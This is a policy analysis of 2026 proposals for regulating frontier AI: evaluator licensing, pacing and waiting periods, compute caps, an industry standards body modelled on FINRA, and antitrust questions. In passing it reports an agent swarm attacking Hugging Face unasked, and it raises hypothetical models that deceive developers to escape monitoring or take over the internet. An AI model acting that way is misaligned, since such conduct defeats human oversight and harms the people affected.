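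Anthropic acknowledges that developers may go "evaluator shopping", choosing whoever asks the least and gives the most lenient assessment. It suggests that the government could license evaluators and make them disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. The government could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, so that none depended on the company it was judging.

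Random assignment is the most useful of these. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator. If one evaluator in five is lenient, a developer that chooses freely can get that one every time, but would get it only a fifth of the time under random assignment. Random assignment needs a decent number of evaluators, though, and Anthropic says that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist yet. Six months is not long to create one. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the work, and perhaps eventually replace the private evaluators.

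### How the government could block a model

Anthropic is less certain about enforcement and offers a set of options. The main one is for an agency to review the published documents and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
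3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Read literally, this means a dangerous model would stay in use without limits, except in extreme cases, even if its developer were fined or barred from releasing new ones.

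Anthropic also suggests ways to stop the agency from abusing its power. One is to require the agency to sue the developer and persuade a court to impose the remedy. Lawsuits are slow, so when a catastrophe is imminent, the agency could get a fast-track hearing or issue a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike.

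Another option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If its scientists believed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the developer and its evaluator both disagreed, the agency could seek a ban only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, biased, rushed or denied access. This would protect developers from political interference, but it would leave the judgment of risk to the evaluator, making it much more dangerous for developers to shop for a lenient one. The protection would largely disappear if the same agency took over the evaluations, because its own finding of significant risk would then count as a violation.

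The rule also gives developers a reason to understate risks, because a company that honestly reports a significant risk gives the agency grounds to act against it. Anthropic proposes banning misleading statements and having the evaluator check the report, but it is hard to prove that an optimistic judgement was dishonest.

Anthropic's framework is not a licence in the ordinary sense, because a developer publishes a system card and releases the model without needing anyone's approval first. Under product approval, it would have to wait until the regulator agreed. If a developer published a risk report on 1 January and released a much stronger model on 1 February, the next report might not be due until 1 July. The framework does not require the evaluator to finish before the release. The closest comparison is a regulator that can order a defective toaster off the shelves without having approved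 it for sale. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests something stricter, since an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers.

Anthropic's June proposal would let the government act on a bad test result but would not require the result before release, while OpenAI's, also from June, would require a government test before release but let the developer ignore the result. A law that combined OpenAI's pre-release test with the government powers Anthropic proposes would be product approval.

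An article on the news site gentic.news raised a more technical objection, that the framework regulates documents rather than systems in operation. The framework does not, for example, require developers to make a model's actions reversible or to put checks between the model and a dangerous action. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer has 15 days to report it. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Anthropic would also require a serious security programme and regular attempts to break into the developer's own systems. Amodei's warning about rigid lists is also a reasonable reply, since a technical safeguard that Congress wrote into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028.

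But that reply does not explain why the list of violations omits serious incidents. Under cabined discretion, an agency that received a report of a deceptive model could not seek a ban on that basis alone. It would have to wait for a risk assessment or an evaluation to show significant danger. Congress could fix this by adding serious incidents to the list.

### From release to training

In September 2026, Amodei turned from the safety of individual models to the speed of the whole field, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over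 the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreement difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

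An embedded evaluator can see things a six-monthly review may miss, including how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own rules day to day. Amodei compared the idea to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who is there by invitation can report a problem but cannot punish anyone for it.

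On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work in practice. Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) partly answered this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general mechanism for pacing the frontier. The law would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had also recommended in some form. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

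The biggest change since June was in what Amodei proposed the government could block. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that the government should be able to block commercial releases and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Including internal work matters because a company can use a model for its own research for months before selling it, and a stolen or uncontrollable model is dangerous even if it has no customers.

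For the speed limit, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could presumably sell the model in the meantime, so the rule would delay its research more than its revenue.

Anthropic's position on state law hardened as well. In June it opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, federal law would displace state law only on the functions it took over, such as catastrophic-risk testing and evaluator licensing. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor.

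A floor avoids the timing gap in the June version, which Khan also found in OpenAI's blueprint. The June condition was that Congress "enacts" a strong law, but the independent evaluations could start six months later, and state rules might lapse in between. Mowshowitz would reverse the June bargain, accepting federal preemption on everyday matters such as deepfakes and content labels but not on frontier safety.

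Both versions leave developers open to lawsuits. In November Amodei wrote that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them.

### Would this be a licence to train?

Under part of the November outline, a company would have to complete a risk assessment whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This clearly would not be licensing, because the company would not need anyone to approve the result. The government's power to intervene would be a power to prohibit, as in June, but at an earlier stage in the model's life.

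The pacing mechanism comes much closer. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted to stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Whether this amounts to licensing depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a company must show an official that it has made the improvements before it continues, it needs a licence, even if Congress calls it something else. If the official must instead show that the improvements are missing, the company can continue until the government proves its case.

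Even the stricter version could not work quite like the licence Altman proposed in 2023. A regulator can check the planned size of a training run before it starts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. The government would have to rely on forecasts, or test the model partway through and decide whether training could continue. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run and then have to stop.

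The waiting period starts as a fixed rule for everyone, and companies don't have to apply for anything. But an agency that can extend the period substantially could stop a company from using a model in its own research until the agency was satisfied, which would amount to requiring approval for internal use.

These powers also give officials more room for judgement than the June framework did. Under that framework, an agency could act only on listed violations, whereas deciding what counts as an "unacceptable risk" requires judgement. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, given the state of the science, but supports the power anyway because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. Supporting it seems right for the most dangerous models, even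 though the government will sometimes block a safe one.

### What Anthropic did on its own

Without waiting for a law, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

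Anthropic also adopted a short version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing down from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

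Two groups of researchers have estimated how long these measures would delay AI development. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress with a mathematical model of how AI speeds up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
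|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
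| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. When the run starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have discovered by then. A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model, but Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

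Lifland's medians come from wide distributions, and he thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is a little too low. His estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Both groups used the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for Anthropic's voluntary measures to provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

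Slowing the whole field was one purpose of the pretraining delay, but Amodei also wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks of work by 100 extra people might achieve much of this, even if the delay postpones superintelligence by only three days. Lifland also sees some value in practising the waiting period before it matters more.

### Capability thresholds or compute caps

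The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei more seriously about how to control the overall pace of AI development. He prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, while the project's researchers would limit the computing power that companies can use to make models more capable.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticised schemes that require a company to stop unless it can convince auditors that its model is safe. Westover argued that such schemes may act too late, like a driver who plans to brake only at the edge of a cliff, and that a company's discoveries could be stolen and misused even if it never releases a dangerous model. Amodei's version partly deals with both problems, because it would cover training as well as release and require better security.

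Westover's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly, even in theory, that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover argues that the likely result is a form of regulatory capture in which companies carry on as before with official approval. Neither Anthropic's evaluator licences nor its random assignment would solve this, because even an honest and independent evaluator needs a test that works.

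A compute cap can be applied without judging whether a model is safe. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a company that uses 64% of its computing power for research into more capable models. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, far longer than a waiting period would. The company could use the rest of its computing power to serve customers or study safety.

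The cap slows careful and careless companies equally, while a threshold at least rewards a company for improving its safeguards. The cap also preserves the leaders' advantage. A company with a million chips could still devote 150,000 to more capable models, while a challenger with 100,000 could devote only 15,000.

Either approach would need someone to check how companies use their computers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a rule delaying the internal use of a new model cannot be verified without audited reports on computing power, because a company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored machines. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could therefore confirm the 14-day wait only if they could account for all the computing power the company uses, including what it rents from others.

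## Google DeepMind and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed compulsory testing, as in OpenAI's proposal, with the power to block a model's release, as in Anthropic's. A private body would test frontier models under federal supervision, and eventually a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning the private body without federal supervision.

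### The July proposal

Hassabis modelled the planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wanted a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the new body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The body would write the tests, and would work with federal agencies and the government's National Labs on those that bear on national security.

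The tests would measure what a model can do in cyberattacks, biology and other dangerous fields. Testers could also check agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. Hassabis also wanted them to check that models reason in text people can read, and that developers watermark AI-generated images. Watermarking is an odd inclusion, since it does nothing to prevent a biological attack and Google DeepMind already has its own watermarking system, SynthID.

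The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own, keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them, and replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. This would eventually reduce the labs' influence over benchmarks, which worried Khan in OpenAI's blueprint, but the first tests will probably shape the later ones.

Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Read literally, this would let a lab submit its model the night before. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them to enter the US market. This is product approval, which is stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic proposed in June. Hassabis does not say what would count as a pass, or who would decide that the tests were good enough to make compulsory. If the companies that fund the body also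 make that decision, they could keep the tests voluntary for as long as they like.

Hassabis would identify frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, by their benchmark scores instead of by training compute. A developer would therefore have to test its model to find out whether the rules covered it, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could let its model score poorly.

It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise as models improve. Suppose the body sets it at 70 points, then raises it to 85 a year later, when the leading models score 95. A new open-weight model that scores 80 would be exempt, although it would have needed a review the year before and is just as capable of helping an attacker. If the threshold stays at 70, the body would have to review that model, along with those of every start-up that has caught up with last year's technology. Hassabis wants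 the thresholds to keep pace with AI's capabilities, which suggests that they would rise. This would spare small developers some reviews but increase the risk to everyone else.

### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It makes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It also examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them.

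The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids nearly all firms to trade securities for the public unless they belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore usually loses its right to do business, whereas a golfer expelled from a club can play somewhere else. Expulsion from FINRA works as the loss of a licence only because Congress made membership compulsory.

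Congress also put FINRA under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which inspects FINRA, has to approve its important rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal to the SEC, so established brokers cannot simply vote to keep out a rival. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably cannot hold that power alone.

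When Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938, a broker could lawfully stay outside. But the law let an association forbid its members to give outsiders better terms than the general public got, so a dealer who stayed out could end up paying retail prices for securities that its competitors bought wholesale. Membership was therefore close to a licence in practice for decades before Congress made it compulsory in 1983.

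If an AI standards body had no law behind it, a developer it expelled could still release its next model immediately.

### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

Much of the industry liked Hassabis's idea. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and several investors among those who praised it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes Hassabis describing the signals from the Trump administration as "very positive" and hoping that the body would be running before the end of the year. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA.

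The White House drafted an executive order, separate from Trump's June order on voluntary testing. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the draft stalled because it lacked enough support inside the administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李, a journalist at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, instead blamed opposition from Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. These explanations may both be right. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against an industry standards body, and that advice could easily have undermined support for the draft.

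According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had already begun talks before Amodei called for common standards in September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

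The government still has some role. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord encourages companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

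Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. Vinh Nguyen, the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to implicitly allow the companies to regulate themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen also predicts that the task force will consider whether the government needs formal powers over the new body. Federal supervision could therefore return after the companies have already written the rules.

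### What the authority would do

The companies provisionally call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. 李 adds that it would spell out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. This could be quite useful, since nobody can tell whether a lab has kept a promise to test a model thoroughly until "thoroughly" is defined.

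Anthropic had suggested that the government license evaluators. Under the September plan, the companies would do this themselves, by certifying auditors through a body set up by the leading labs. An auditor that annoyed those labs could lose its certificate. The authority would need independent directors and secure funding to prevent this. FINRA has public-interest directors on its board for a similar reason.

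The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, as CAISI already does to some extent. 李 reports that some members of the group doubted CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add more, but nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. Two sets of tests might catch more problems, but a developer that did badly on one and well on the other would presumably advertise the better result.

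In September the group was still discussing who should run the authority. The names included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

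Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. 李 cautions that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Both have rare expertise, but they would also have conflicts of interest, because METR is the kind of organisation the authority would certify and OpenAI is one of the companies whose conduct it would judge. The field is so small that the authority could hardly avoid such conflicts, but it could bar advisers from decisions about their own organisations.

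The biggest gap is enforcement. Stan notes that the reports do not specify what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Without a law, it could publicly name the company, withdraw a certificate or end the company's membership. Members could also sign a contract allowing the authority to fine them. But a company facing a large fine might prefer to resign, and the authority would be reluctant to lose one of the three companies that created it.

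### Which companies would take part

The reports name only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as planners. Microsoft had earlier founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, with those three companies, and Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House accord, but signing it did not commit them to join the authority. Huang and Zuckerberg had both opposed the government version.

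李 reports that the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers. The authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This might be attractive to Meta in the short run, because it could release a model while its three competitors waited for test results. Common standards are supposed to end that kind of race. Meta would be worse off later if the authority's tests became compulsory, because its competitors would have written them.

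Open-source developers have more reason to worry, and some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and exclude them from setting standards. Hassabis's plan gave open-source developers seats on the board, but in September the companies had not settled the membership rules, so it was unclear whether those seats would survive. Fees will also matter, and the authority could follow FINRA in charging larger firms more.

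KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found that start-up founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco were delighted by the White House's hands-off approach. But founders who want the government to leave the industry alone may not want Google to take its place.

### The case against self-policing

Zuckerberg and Huang objected to more regulation. Most other critics thought the companies were offering too little. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, as a critic of industry self-policing.

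Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts that self-regulatory organisations can do a narrow job but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. FINRA supports this argument because it has always had compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, so its record cannot show that a private body would work without them. The companies have adopted FINRA's model of letting an industry write its own rules, but without the government's power to reject them.

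Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about a dangerous technology without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Even if the authority's tests were excellent, voters could not remove the people who chose how much risk to accept.

The choice of tests is also partly political. Nguyen expects that the companies, left to themselves, would test whether AI can improve itself, how dangerous its abilities are and how well people can control it. National security officials would also ask whether a model could work out classified information, and civil society groups would ask whether it leaks personal data. Nguyen would therefore give public-interest groups, government laboratories and large users of AI, such as hospitals and banks, their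 own membership category. If the companies rejected their demands, these members could complain publicly or go to a government overseer. The overseer is essential because the companies could otherwise hear the demands without acting on them.

The companies' best reply is that a private body can start sooner and adapt faster. Lehane was willing to begin without the government, and Hassabis wanted to revise the tests every few months. Government supervision can be slow. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, and if an AI regulator took that long to approve each set of tests, they could not be revised every few months.

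A supervisor could approve the standards body's procedure for writing tests rather than every test, and step in if the body abused that procedure. Hassabis made his argument about speed for a federally supervised body, so he evidently thought speed and supervision were compatible. The companies preferred supervision but went ahead without it after the White House plan stalled.

If the government does not act, a private authority is clearly better than nothing, because it could test models in 2027 that otherwise only their developers would examine. But it could also give Congress an excuse to wait. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating new organisations, which may not solve the problem. The forum's founders now want another body, which lends this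 view some support.

### What would turn membership into a licence

As reported in September, the authority would not license anyone. Congress could change that by enacting the second stage of Hassabis's plan and forbidding the release of frontier models that had not passed the authority's tests. After the *Alpine* decision, Congress would probably also have to let a government agency review the results. The companies therefore made it harder for their authority to gain compulsory powers later by dropping federal supervision.

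A de facto licence would not need an act of Congress, and state audit rules are perhaps the easiest route to one. If a state required frontier developers to hire an outside auditor and accepted only auditors certified by the authority, every developer selling there would have to satisfy an auditor the authority had approved. The state might see this as a sensible way to avoid incompetent auditors.

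OpenAI's proposed condition on federal purchasing could have a similar effect. If the government recognised the authority's evaluations and CAISI was too busy to provide its own, a developer that wanted to sell to the federal government would have to be evaluated by a body its competitors had set up.

The companies could also put pressure on outsiders directly. Google could require developers to have the authority's certificate before it rents them computing power or lists their apps in its Android app store. The brokers' association used its members' business in much the same way before 1983, but a statute allowed this. Google and its partners would have no such permission and would run a serious antitrust risk. Nvidia could apply even more pressure by selling its best chips only to certified developers, although Huang's opposition makes that unlikely.

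In any of these cases, a developer that failed to get a certificate would be worse off than a broker rejected by FINRA, because the broker can appeal to the SEC. The developer would have to either persuade the authority to change its mind or sue it.

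## Antitrust law and companies that write standards together

A developer that sued the Standards Authority would probably rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that bans agreements in restraint of trade. Section 1 applies only when separate parties agree, so Anthropic was free to delay its next model by six weeks on its own. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had promised one another to wait, they would have run a serious legal risk. A company that loses a private section 1 case pays three times the damage it caused, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes.

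### From a shared test to a cap on training

Most business agreements restrain trade a little, so courts forbid only the unreasonable ones. They usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means companies cannot defend them by arguing that they did any good. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and a bare agreement among rivals to limit output is another.

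Agreeing on a shared test method carries fairly little antitrust risk. If three labs agree on how to measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, each can still release what it likes, and customers can compare the results. A court would apply the rule of reason, and the labs would probably win, provided they did not also discuss prices or launch dates.

Refusing to certify non-members is riskier, and the outcome depends mainly on whether a developer can do business without the certificate. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court would not automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a shop, because nobody had shown that it had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. The Court had been harsher in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A manufacturer alleged that a trade association had denied its gas burner a seal of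 approval after unfair tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Court let the claim go ahead without requiring proof of wider harm to the public. If Google refused to rent computing power to developers without the authority's certificate, it would be in much the same position as the gas companies.

A joint cap on training carries the most antitrust risk of the three. If the labs agreed to train nothing above 10^27 FLOP next year, they would be agreeing to compete less, and their customers would get worse models. The labs could argue that nobody sells a training run, so the cap is not an ordinary limit on output and should be judged under the rule of reason. They might still lose, because the rule of reason counts only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers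 defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that question to Congress.

Governments have also pursued companies for slowing down technology together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Those agreements made cars dirtier, whereas the AI companies would argue that a slowdown makes AI safer. That difference matters morally, but it is a weak legal defence after *Professional Engineers*.

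Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

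According to Stan, the complaint does not allege that the safety fears are fake. That is sensible, since sincerity would be a poor defence. The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that there was an agreement. Several executives said that everyone should slow down, but that is not the same as promising each other to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic also later paused at different times and gave different reasons.

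### The boiler and the plastic pipe

In two cases in the 1980s, the Supreme Court found that even a standard that looks technical can be used to hurt a competitor.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades, but in 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, whose device had a time delay. A McDonnell vice-president was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the committee's chairman worked together on a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay complied. The society forwarded the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that such a device might be unsafe.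 McDonnell's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

The society argued that it should not pay for a scheme it had not approved and did not benefit from. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because the men had used the authority the society gave them. The Standards Authority will need experts from the labs to write and interpret its tests, and it could be liable in the same way if one of those experts used the position to damage a rival.

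*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a standard that a private fire-safety association publishes. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, and many insurers will not cover buildings that don't follow it. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, and wanted the 1981 edition to approve it. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, joined other steel companies in recruiting 230 people to become members of the association and vote no. Allied's recruits included the wife of a sales director and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. At the annual meeting, organisers directed the recruits by walkie-talkie and hand signals, and plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

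The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. In Yandle's terms, Allied was both bootlegger and Baptist. The jury still found it liable and awarded damages of $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

Allied mainly argued that companies may lobby the government, even for selfish reasons, and that influencing a code that governments adopt counts as lobbying. The Court rejected this argument because the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. The AI companies therefore face much less legal risk if they ask Congress together for a speed limit than if they agree on one among themselves. That gives them a reason, unrelated to keeping out competitors, to want a law.

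### Rules for a fair standards body

Both cases suggest that a standards body should be open to the companies it affects. But the steel companies were able to win because anyone could join the association and vote, so an open body also has to balance the votes. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, has traditionally looked for safety standards committees in which no single interest group has more than a third of the members. On a committee of nine, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could fill three seats but would need support from evaluators, customers or other outsiders to pass anything.

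Published reasons would have helped Hydrolevel, which learned from a former customer about the damaging letter. The scheme would have been much harder to carry out if the society had published each interpretation with its reasons and barred anyone with a financial interest from writing it. Indian Head could appeal, but the association's board rejected its case because the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them. An appeal panel therefore needs the power to decide whether the result was fair, and its members should not work for the companies that won the vote.

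In the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, Congress gave legal protection to standards bodies with these safeguards. If a body has open procedures, balanced interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus, courts judge its standards work under the rule of reason, and it can limit its liability to actual damages by notifying the government of that work. These protections would help the Standards Authority if it adopted such procedures, but they do not extend to the companies that take part, including the labs.

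### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, went further on 23 July 2026 with the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Their bill would let companies exchange information or assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff, to deal with a serious AI security risk. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI in order to reduce such risks, as long as they notified the Justice Department in writing first.

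The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- help with biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapons
- serious damage to critical infrastructure
- loss of human control over AI
- self-improvement that creates one of the dangers above
- weak security that creates one of them or lets a hostile state in

Anyone outside the federal government could take part, including start-ups, evaluators, cloud providers and state governments. The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), mentions agreements made through CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and other industry consortia, which would presumably include the Standards Authority. But the bill doesn't require companies to invite anyone, so three labs could make an agreement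 and leave out a fourth.

The companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. Those receiving information would need internal controls to stop their staff from using it commercially. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their case, or if their agreement was likely to make the risks worse overall.

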